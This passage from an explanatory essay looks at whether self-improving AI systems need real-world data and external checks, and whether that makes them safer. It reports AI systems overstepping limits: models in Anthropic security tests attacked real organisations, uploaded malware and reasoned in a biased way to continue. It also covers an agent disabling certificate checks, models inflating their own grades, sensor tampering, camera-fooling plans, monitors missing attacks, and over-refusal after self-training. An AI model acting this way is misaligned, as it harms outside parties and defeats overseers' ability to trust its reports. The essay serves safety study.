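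Adding modalities could help here, because a thermometer supplies real data in a domain that a camera misses. Putting more cameras in more kitchens wouldn't help. But if the total amount of real data is fixed, covering more domains leaves less for each. When the developer gives each of two domains 5 percent instead of giving one of them 10 percent, about 60 percent of the error in each domain remains after ten rounds.

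Learning in one domain may also improve another. If a fraction s of the correction carries over, the freezer error is multiplied by 1 − sα each round. With s = 0.2, 82 percent of the error remains after ten rounds. Evidence from ordinary training suggests that s varies a lot. Aurora's training on weather helped it forecast ocean waves, but adding captioned images made Tong and colleagues' models slightly worse at predicting text, which would correspond to a negative s.

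### Replacing data and keeping it

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with experiments published in 2024. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), they trained each model on data generated by the previous model and found two stages. In the first, errors build up and the models drift from the original data. In the second, rare events disappear for good. The experiments included simple statistical models and OPT, a family of language models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping 10 percent of the original data coincided with lower perplexity in the smallest OPT model.

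Those experiments mostly replaced old data with new output. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep the old data and add the new output to it. In that case, test error can stay bounded however many rounds of training there are.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each batch has 100 falls, the first batch is real, and each later one comes from a model's current estimate of the breakage rate. A single batch typically misses the true rate of 60 percent by about 5 points. With replacement, the misses add up, and after ten batches the typical error is about 15 points. If the developer keeps everything, the second batch is only half of the pool, the third is a third, and so on. The variance is then at most

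(variance of one batch) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65, so the typical error stays below about 6.3 points.

Keeping old data prevents decline, but it doesn't correct errors in the first batch. Training also takes more compute each round because the pool of data grows. Li and colleagues note that models can still get worse if they train on a fixed-size sample from that pool.

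Other theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with a bounded error, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. The proof concerns what happens as the amount of data increases, so it doesn't imply that a trace of synthetic text would noticeably harm a model trained on a fixed amount.

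### A code study in which 5 percent was not enough

Song and colleagues tested whether filtering could prevent decline in models that write code. In each of five rounds, a model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. Some filters were fixed checks, such as whether a program compiled or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. Others used the model's own assessments, such as how much more probability it assigned to "good" than to "bad" as a description of the program.

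Every model finished with a lower score than it started with. The table shows the best result for each type of filter, measured as the percentage of generated solutions that passed all the tests in HumanEval+, a set of programming problems.

| Model | Start | No filter | Fixed check | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
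| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

The researchers conclude that stable training needs external verification. Their theory gives a good reason to distrust a model's own judgement. If p(c) is the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the filter accepts it, the accepted programs have the distribution

q(c) = p(c) r(c) / Z

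where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the filter comes to accept everything the model writes equally often, r(c) equals Z and q is the same as p. The filter then does nothing, and the model is back to imitating itself. In one case the model's scores for its own programs did rise while fewer of the programs were correct.

The results support the conclusion less strongly than the theory does. The model's own judgement gave the best final score in three of the four rows above, and on another benchmark, MBPP+, two of the four models did best with no filter. But the external checks were weak. A program can compile and still return the wrong answer, and none of the fixed checks in the main comparison tested whether it did what the task asked.

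The researchers also replaced 250 of the 5,000 training examples (5 percent) with fresh, verified ones. After five rounds, the model had kept 18 percent of its starting score with both the filter and the fresh examples, 25 percent with the filter alone, and 36 percent with neither.

This seems to contradict the mixture formula, which predicts that any real data reduces the error. But the formula leaves out errors that training itself adds. If each round adds a new error d,

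error(t+1) = (1 − α) × error(t) + d

If the error starts at zero and each round adds d, the error after five rounds is 5d without real data and 4.5d with 5 percent real data, a difference that would be easy to miss. In the long run the error settles at d/α, where α is the share of real data. That is 20d for a 5 percent share and 2d for a 50 percent share. A small share of real data can therefore be far too little to offset the error added in each round.

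That explains why the fresh examples made little difference, but not why the score was lower with them. Song and colleagues don't report how much this comparison varied over repeated runs, so the order of the three results may be partly chance. Repeated fine-tuning may also have caused some of the decline, because each round continued from the last round's weights. *SIGMA* is designed to separate these causes. One version restarts from the same base model each round, and the other doesn't. The code models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. The study is good evidence that 5 percent isn't a safe rule, but it gives only weak evidence about what share would be enough.

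### Mathematics with known answers

Self-training works much better when the filter checks the reasoning as well as the final answer. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to 7,473 school mathematics problems. In every round, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a rule decided which to keep. The strictest rule required the correct final answer and also checked the steps, for example by recalculating the arithmetic with a separate program.

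| Solutions kept | Start | Best of 5 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| Those matching the model's most common answer | 80.5% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those with the correct answer | 80.5% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Those with the correct answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The step checks rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers. Those solutions had reached the right number through faulty steps, and training on them would have taught the model to repeat those errors. The benefit carried over to a harder set of problems, where accuracy rose from 45.5 to 51.2 percent, although all the training problems came from the easier set.

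This required people to write the problems and supply the answers, but it required no new observations of the physical world. Without known answers, only the rule that kept the most common answer improved accuracy, and it did almost as well as checking just the answer.

Majority voting works here because the model was already right about 80 percent of the time. If five independent attempts at a yes-or-no question are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. At 40 percent, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time, so training on the majority answers would reinforce the errors. The benefit also disappears when the attempts share a mistake, such as always answering that a fallen glass has shattered.

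### Rewards for agreement that ignore the image

Shared mistakes are a particular risk when models train on pictures without labels. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common design in which a model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a question about a picture, and the solver answers it several times. Training then treats a substitute for the true answer, often the solver's most common answer, as correct.

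That reward does not depend on whether the solver used the picture. Suppose the picture shows an intact glass on the floor and the question asks what happened to the glass. A model that answers "it shattered" all eight times, out of habit, gets the full reward, while one that examines the picture and answers correctly six times out of eight gets less. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that greater agreement in such systems did not lead to better interpretation of the images.

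The questions can deteriorate as well. *RISE* (2026) reports that without explicit controls, the questions became less varied over time, and more of them contained errors or seemed difficult while having little to do with the picture. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) warns that long training of this kind can favor whichever patterns were dominant early on. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* finds that errors in earlier designs grew as the rounds continued.

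Real photographs can therefore provide external correction only if the training signal depends on what they contain. Adding a second generative model doesn't provide that correction. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) includes a set-up that repeatedly fine-tunes an image captioner and an image generator together. If the captioner describes every fallen glass as shattered and the generator draws shards for every such caption, the pictures and captions will agree, even though some fallen glasses don't break.

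One remedy is to discard questions that the model can answer without the picture. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* does this, and also drops questions that the solver gets right in all or none of eight attempts. The method turns each picture into a structured description, has a program compute the answer from that description, and checks the claims behind the answer against the picture. However, the same model describes, solves and checks, so if it can't see a hairline crack, it may miss the crack at every stage.

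*Evidence-RL* (2026) makes the reward depend on the relevant part of the picture. For an answer y to question q about image I, it measures

s = log p(y | I, q) − log p(y | I without one region, q)

To remove a region, the method replaces its vectors with an average of the neighbouring ones. If removing the glass lowers the probability of "shattered" from 0.9 to 0.3, s is about 1.1. If the probability falls only to 0.88, s is about 0.02, and the answer probably came from learned patterns rather than the glass. The method compares this drop with the effect of removing other regions of similar size, and rewards correct answers more when the relevant region mattered more.

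This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across nine benchmarks from 61.2 to 67.1. Five other training methods changed the same model's average by −1.1 to +2.8 points. The training used known answers and object outlines from a labeled photo collection, so people still supplied part of the correction. It also tests only whether an answer depends on the right region of the image, and an answer can meet that test and still be wrong.

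### Correction without senses

Besides program tests and proof checkers, games can provide external correction without sensory data. A chess program can generate every game it learns from, because the rules determine who won, whatever the program predicted. Zenil and colleagues use such cases to argue that a system can keep improving even as the share of human or real-world data approaches zero, as long as something independent of the system determines what counts as success.

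Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that self-improving systems rely on, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They found that the strength of demonstrated improvement follows this ranking. They also cite work showing that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and say that nearly all recent systems for refining answers use an external signal.

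Why can a model get better at mathematics without new observations but not learn the breakage rate of glasses that way? The data-processing inequality gives part of the answer. If M is some fact about the world, D is everything a system has observed, and Y is anything it computes from D alone, then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Computation can't add information about M that the observations lack. It can make existing information usable, though. The factors of a large number follow from the number itself, even if finding them takes years. Mathematical truths follow from axioms that a system already has, so search and checking can uncover more of them. Whether thin glasses usually survive a fall onto cork doesn't follow from any text that fails to mention it.

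The available checks therefore cover different kinds of error:

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | An invalid step in a formal proof | Whether the axioms describe the real situation |
| Program tests | Wrong output on the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs, or tests of the wrong thing |
| Game rules | A losing strategy | Anything outside the game |
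| Simulator | A plan that fails under the simulated physics | Errors in the simulated physics |
| Passive recordings | A false prediction about what was recorded | Rare events and untried interventions |
| Automated laboratory | A false prediction about a chosen experiment | Quantities that no instrument measures |

An automated laboratory is the most complete of these for physical questions. Software proposes an experiment, machines carry it out, and instruments return the result. A system that expected mats to protect glasses could test this by having glasses dropped onto a mat a hundred times. But a laboratory is slower than a test suite, and it only helps with quantities it can control and measure. Zenil and colleagues point out that an open-ended investigation also has to decide what to measure and which instruments to build, so the system helps design the tests of its own beliefs. The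 tests also fail as a check if the system falsifies the measurements.

Good tests help a company train its next model to write better software more than video does, but a proof checker can't replace measurement when the model has to make predictions about glasses, freezers or robots.

### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that a new generation of AI agents will reach superhuman abilities by "learning predominantly from experience" instead of from human data. Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, where he worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the field's founders. Sutton argued in 2019 that methods relying on learning and large amounts of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*).

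The essay treats the limit of human data as inherent. A model that learns from what people have written can combine it in new ways, but has little means of detecting when everyone is wrong. According to the newsletter Turing Post, Silver and Sutton want agents to act in a real or richly simulated world and learn from rewards based on the consequences of their actions rather than on human opinions of their answers.

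This is better evidence that self-improving systems need external correction than that they need more modalities. An agent can learn from experience through text alone by running its own programs and observing when they fail, whereas training on a million hours of recorded video never shows a model the results of its own actions. The essay is a forecast by two people with a long-standing commitment to this approach, and its evidence is strongest where success is easy to measure, as in games. Many real consequences take months to appear, and some, such as a bridge collapse, are too harmful to learn from by trial and error.

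### How much AI research AI systems now do

AI systems already produce much of the code used to build their successors. Chen and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Li and colleagues report Google's statement that AI generates 75 percent of its new code and that engineers approve it. Both figures come from companies that sell these tools. They also measure volume, and a thousand lines of routine code may matter less to the next model than one decision about its training data.

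People still make most of those decisions. Chen and colleagues describe current systems as advanced at carrying out research but limited in choosing which problems matter. Automated researchers also write fluent papers whose claims are hard to verify. In nearly all the work they surveyed, an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the results, and very few systems revise their own standard of success without human review. The most advanced work may differ, since outsiders know only what the laboratories publish.

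Code is also the part of AI research with the best automatic checks, which may be why automation has gone furthest there. A test suite can show that a training program runs as intended, but not that the program's training data gives the right breakage rate for glasses, or that this rate is worth measuring.

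## Would closer contact with the world make self-improvement safer?

A proof checker or a laboratory test can expose a self-improving system's mistakes, but this makes the system safer only where mistakes cause the harm. Closer contact with the world could reveal errors before successors inherit them, give goals something real to refer to, improve the predictions that safety checks rely on, and reduce the number of situations that are unfamiliar to the system. The worry in all four cases is that a system with bad aims can also use accurate beliefs.

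### Catching errors before a successor inherits them

A model that wrongly expects thin mats to protect falling glasses can pass the mistake on in the training examples it writes for its successor. Observation can prevent this only if the error has visible effects, the evidence arrives before the successor's training starts, and the developer acts on it.

Later evidence may not remove an error from a self-improving system, because real data corrects an inherited error only if it exposes that error. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent edits both a second agent and its own procedure for making edits. Some tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects because no outside authority vouches for them. The editing agent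 added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Presumably nothing in that benchmark penalised the instruction.

Many errors also take longer to appear than the next model takes to train. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a mistake took six months to cause visible harm, several successors could inherit it by then. Observation therefore protects best against errors that a quick test can reveal.

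### Goals that refer to people and objects

An ontology here is the set of objects and states that a system's internal model of the world distinguishes. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, within that model, the things the system's goals are supposed to be about. For example, a system can't follow the instruction "don't break the glasses" unless something in its model corresponds to glasses.

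Self-improvement makes this harder because the ontology can change. Peter de Blanc studied that case in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considered an agent that assigns values to the states in its old model and then adopts a better model with different states. His proposal was to look for a mapping between the two that preserves, as far as possible, how one state leads to another. The agent can then carry its values across:

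new value(s′) = Σₛ P(s | s′) × old value(s)

where P(s | s′) is how strongly the mapping links the new state s′ to the old state s. Suppose the old model has only "intact", worth 1, and "broken", worth 0, while the new one also has "cracked". If the mapping links "cracked" to "intact" with weight 0.7, a cracked glass is worth 0.7.

But the mapping depends only on how the states behave. Someone who wants to drink from the glass and someone who wants to display it may disagree about whether a crack matters, and more footage of cracked glasses can't show what the person giving the instruction meant. Small errors can also build up. If each change of model preserved a goal 95 percent of the time, and nobody repaired the failures, the goal would survive ten changes about 60 percent of the time.

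The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a more optimistic view. John Wentworth, the researcher most associated with it, argues that the world itself favors certain summaries, so that people and very different AI systems will tend to use the same ones. In later work with David Lorell, he defined a "natural latent" as a hidden variable Λ that meets two conditions. Once Λ is known, the observations tell you nothing more about each other:

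P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)

A variable Λ is a natural latent over a set of observations if it accounts for all the connections between them and can still be worked out when any one of them is left out. For example, the type of a glass is a natural latent over its weight, the look of its rim and the sound it makes when tapped if it accounts for all the connections between these three and any two of them are enough to identify it.

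Wentworth and Lorell proved that when two learners make the same predictions about the observations, a natural latent in one model can be computed from any variable in the other that meets the first condition. So if "glass" is a natural latent for people, it can be recovered from a machine's model that makes the same predictions and has a variable meeting that condition. Extra modalities could help, since the sound of tapping a glass gives a second way to identify it when it looks like plastic.

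The theorem doesn't establish which human concepts qualify. "Glass" is a good candidate, but "consent" and "ownership" depend on promises and laws that may leave no trace in most observations. The theorem also applies only when the two learners already make the same predictions. Models trained on text and on images agree much more about broad categories than about individual items, so the hypothesis is better supported for ordinary objects than for fine distinctions. Even if a model has a clear representation of people, somebody still has to make its goals depend on that representation.

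### Checking an action against its predicted consequences

Some safety proposals put a predictor between an AI system and the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories:

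P(harm | action) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

When another AI system proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that it would do serious harm. A guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit.

The mats show why accurate predictions matter for safety. Suppose one theory holds that a glass dropped on a mat breaks 5 percent of the time, and another holds that it breaks 60 percent of the time. Footage from the original homes can't show which is right, because no glass landed on a mat there. If the predictor gives the first theory a probability of 80 percent and the second 20 percent, it estimates the chance of breakage as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 percent. A guardrail with a limit of 20 percent would let the system drop the glass.

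In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and other colleagues analyzed a more cautious rule that uses the worst estimate from any theory that is still plausible. That rule would block the drop, but it would also block many harmless actions. Experiments eliminate theories, so the rule blocks fewer harmless actions. If six of ten test glasses broke on the mat, the evidence would favor the second theory by more than 90,000 to 1. This is probably the clearest way contact with the world could make a system safer, provided the true theory is among those the predictor considers.

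David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a stricter version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a world model, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the risk, that anyone can check. The proof concerns the model, so any guarantee about the world also depends on how accurate the model is. If δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event, then

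P(harm in the world) ≤ P(harm in the model) + δ

If the real risk can exceed the model's risk by up to δ, and δ is 5 percentage points, then a proof that the risk in the model is at most 0.1 percent guarantees only that the real risk is at most 5.1 percent. Better data can lower δ, but measuring δ for actions that nobody has tried is very difficult. The specification is a separate problem, because even a perfect model of falling glass doesn't define harm.

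Both proposals have attracted support. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, and Dalrymple has led a British government research programme, Safeguarded AI. But much of the published argument is still theoretical, and the 2024 paper on the cautious rule lists practical guardrails among its open problems. A capable system that searches through thousands of plans may also find the few that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, just as a planner can exploit rare errors in its world model.

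### Fewer unfamiliar situations

A model can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour either goal.

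More varied training can separate such goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. The argument for multimodal training is that varied data covers more situations, so the model meets fewer unfamiliar ones in deployment.

But more varied training helps only if it breaks the correlation between the intended goal and the unintended one. Adding music to CoinRun would introduce a new modality, but every coin would still be at the end of its level. Because developers don't know in advance which unintended goal a model has learned, adding variety in general is a reasonable precaution, but it can't be relied on to break the correlation that matters.

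Even a large reduction in unfamiliar situations may not be enough for a system that makes many decisions. If one situation in a thousand is unfamiliar, a system is almost certain to meet at least one over 10,000 decisions. If the rate falls to one in 10,000, the chance is still 63 percent. Self-improvement also creates new situations, because a more capable successor can do things its predecessor could not, including things nobody has recorded.

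### What happened in Anthropic's tests

If false beliefs cause harmful behaviour, better evidence should change that behaviour. Some security tests that went wrong allow a partial check of this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

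Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in a later assessment, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. By then, its researchers had replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence to see whether the models acted differently.

| Model | How its reasoning described the target | What changed its behaviour in replays |
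|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, assumed to be part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, with brief doubts | Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped its original plan |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until near the end | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real stopped it every time |

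Two of the three models described real systems as simulated for most of their runs, but that description doesn't fully explain what they did. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. At one point in the replays, stronger signs of a real network led it to describe the target as possibly real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it acted against outside systems in about 45 percent of runs either way.

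More evidence would probably not have corrected Mythos 5's description either. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output by itself, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces likely to have come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

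The research model fits the false-belief explanation better. In the original run, it recognised a real company and stopped. But it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point, and in none when the researchers made the company look fictional. When they gave it a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its assigned target. So the pressure to finish the task seems to have mattered as well as the mistaken belief.

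Opus 4.7 correctly believed that the company was real and attacked it anyway. It was missing information about what it had permission to do, which a camera could not have supplied but a sentence in its instructions could have. The incidents also give reason for caution about predictive guardrails. One type of monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch such behaviour reliably.

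The replays are only moderately strong evidence, because other AI models graded many of the results and the transcripts still contained earlier harmful actions. They also didn't test new senses or multimodal training. But they show that a model can have good evidence about its surroundings, interpret it correctly when asked, and still act as if it were irrelevant.

### Accurate beliefs and bad aims

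In decision theory, an agent rates an action by combining what it expects with what it wants:

value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

P stands for the agent's predictions and U for how much it wants each outcome. Recordings of falling glass can make P more accurate, but the formula works equally well whether the system wants to keep glasses intact or smash them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

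One reply is that a system that already wants to help people needs to know what hurts them. It could learn some of this from footage of someone cutting a hand on broken glass and from recordings of what people say afterwards. This reply is sound, but it assumes the system has good aims from the start, and a system without them would learn how to hurt people from the same footage.

A second reply is that language models don't store P and U separately, so training on the world may change their aims as well as their beliefs. That is true, but the change could make those aims better or worse. Pu and colleagues cite work showing that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

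Better predictions would also make a badly aimed system more effective. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of systems have bad aims. Better predictions lower the chance that each of the others causes an accident from 5 to 2 percent, but raise a badly aimed system's chance of doing deliberate harm from 20 to 40 percent. For every 10,000 systems, there are 297 fewer accidents and 20 more deliberate harms, so the change is worthwhile only if a deliberate harm is less than about 15 times as bad as an accident. Any real estimate would need a value for each of these numbers, and supporters and critics disagree largely about how likely and how severe the deliberate harms are.

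Supporters of Scientist AI would answer that developers can keep the accurate predictor separate from any system that acts. This reduces the danger as long as the separation holds. But a company that owns such a predictor has a commercial reason to connect it to an agent, and a thief who copies it could do the same.

### Values in data that a system chooses

Aims can also shift unintentionally when AI systems select the data for their successors. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler wrote a research agenda on this in 2023. They expected future systems to look for gaps in their own knowledge and run experiments to fill them. They considered this riskier than improvements to training algorithms, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data.

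One example is a model that has a slight bias against a group of people and helps clean training data by removing texts it finds implausible. It removes favorable texts about the group slightly more often than unfavorable ones, so its successor is more biased and removes even more of the favorable ones.

A simple calculation shows how fast this can go. Suppose 10 percent of the texts express some attitude, and each model is 1.2 times as likely to keep those texts as others. If x is the share that expresses the attitude, the next round's share is

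new x = 1.2x / (1 + 0.2x)

The share reaches 41 percent after ten rounds and 81 percent after twenty. It levels off at about 51 percent if a tenth of each round's data is human text that no model has filtered, and at about 12 percent if half is. But only data that reflects the original mix of attitudes has this effect. Temperature readings and video of falling glasses could improve the model's grasp of physics without slowing the drift.

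*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) gives a similar warning based on a more abstract model. As synthetic text replaces human text in this model, behaviour could settle into a stable pattern unlike that of people. The paper illustrates this possibility but does not measure it in real systems.

Experiments on shorter sequences of updates have found changes in how safely agents behave. Pu and colleagues describe a study in which agents that learned from their own successes on harmless tasks became more likely to take unsafe actions. Agents that learned from examples of refusal took fewer unsafe actions but also refused more legitimate requests. There is little evidence on longer sequences, so it remains unclear whether safety requirements survive when a system repeatedly revises the procedure that produces its updates.

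The meanings of words can also drift, which matters because people give AI systems their goals in words. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. On tasks that were new to the model, reinforcement learning changed its language more than fine-tuning did. Even models that started out identical and trained on the same task became harder for each other to read. The external check on the answers did not keep the reasoning behind them intelligible. The paper also proves that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can expect, so developers may have to give up some performance to keep a model's reasoning readable.

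A model that works in several modalities can also drift if its descriptions stop matching what it produces. Pope and his colleagues give an early example, in which they asked GPT-4 to draw pictures with typed characters. GPT-4 described its failed drawing as a success when it could still see the request, but as an abstract shape when it couldn't. A model that describes its own code as secure merely because somebody asked for secure code would be much more dangerous.

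To detect drift, Pope and his colleagues proposed generating many responses from a model and its successor, grouping them by topic, and looking for groups that come mostly from one of the two. If 90 percent of the positive statements about geese came from the successor, training had probably made it more likely to praise geese. The method can find changes that nobody thought to test for. People, or another model whose values haven't drifted in the same direction, must still judge whether a change is harmful.

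### Would better perception speed up the loop?

If contact with the world makes each model more capable, it may also shorten the time to the next one and leave people less time to find problems. AI already seems to be speeding up model development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published.

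These figures don't show that perception contributed. Anthropic's main models accept text and images but not sound or sensor readings, and much of AI research consists of writing code and analysing results, tasks that text already covers. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. If data isn't the bottleneck, adding recordings may not speed up the loop much. The objection is stronger for robotics and for designing chips or materials, where better physical predictions could remove a real obstacle.

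Real-world tests might even slow self-improvement down, because glasses take as long to fall as they always have. If a share w of each development cycle goes to physical tests and AI makes everything else k times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If tests take up half of the development cycle and the rest becomes ten times as fast, the whole cycle becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. But tests slow development only if developers wait for the results before they train the next model, and a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive not to wait. Training on existing recordings doesn't cause this delay, since a system can train on a million hours of old video without waiting for anything to happen.

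## Can a system be misled by its own sensors?

Physical tests can correct a self-improving system only if their readings are accurate. A sensor's reading can change while what it measures stays the same. Suppose a developer rewards a system whenever the thermometer in a shop's freezer shows −18 °C. The system can earn the reward by keeping the fish cold, but it would earn just as much if the thermometer were stuck at −18 °C. Training reinforces whatever behavior produces that reading. Sensor tampering, also called measurement tampering, means making a measurement look right without making the measured thing right.

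### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a device that sits between an agent and the world and rewrites what the agent observes. If the world sends e at time t, the agent receives

o(t) = d(e(t))

where d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first d passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would start to use the box.

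A reinforcement-learning agent would, because its reward arrives as part of its observations and the box can set that reward to its maximum of 1. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is then worth at least p per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The first is larger once

p > 1 / (2 − r)

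With r = 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

An agent with a fixed goal that could control its own observations would use that control to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that only tries to predict its observations correctly would use it to replace a complicated world with an easily predictable signal. A model trained on a fixed set of recordings can't do this, because it has no influence over what they contain. The argument starts to apply when a system helps choose or produce its own training data.

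Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box. It values observations that rule out theories about the world, and a signal it wrote itself rules out very few. But such an agent isn't necessarily safe, since it could learn a lot by breaking things.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard responds by defining what an agent wants in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants cold fish gains nothing from a stuck thermometer if its model includes the fault. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, which is another argument for the world models discussed earlier. Training must also make the system value cold fish instead of a cold reading, which is difficult because the training signal usually comes from readings.

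In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a simple case of a system controlling its own sensor by letting two language models grade their own work. When the grade set the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. When an outside score set the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

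In a third version, the models graded themselves but the grade didn't count. Their grades for summaries were still about 0.55 higher than their accuracy, compared with 0.92 when the grade did count, so more than half of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. Inflation was also much smaller, about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The experiment is good evidence that the incentive works as Ring and Orseau described, but weak evidence about cameras, because writing down a high grade takes no skill.

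### A diamond that exists only on camera

The agent in the box deceives itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that could have accurate information about the world while people see only a misleading picture.

In one thought experiment, a system guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show after any plan of action, and another searches for the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. People can follow simple plans, but they have to judge complicated ones by the video alone. Some plan may end with the diamond gone and the camera still showing it, and people would approve that video as readily as if the diamond were still there.

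To predict that video correctly, the model has to take into account that the camera no longer shows the room. The truth about the diamond therefore affects its calculations, even though it doesn't appear in the output. Christiano and colleagues ask how to extract that information from the model.

The obvious method is to train an extra part, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the answers for simple cases in which they are certain. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

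- The *direct translator* puts what the model has worked out about the room into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

They differ only where the video would fool a person, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases. As with the two rules for colliding spheres, more examples of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

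Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 50 wrong because a shadow hid an empty pedestal. The direct translator disagrees with 50 labels and the human simulator with none, so training favours the human simulator. So a model can have the right information and still learn to report what the camera shows. Adding a microphone doesn't remove the problem, because a human simulator can also predict what a person would believe after watching and listening.

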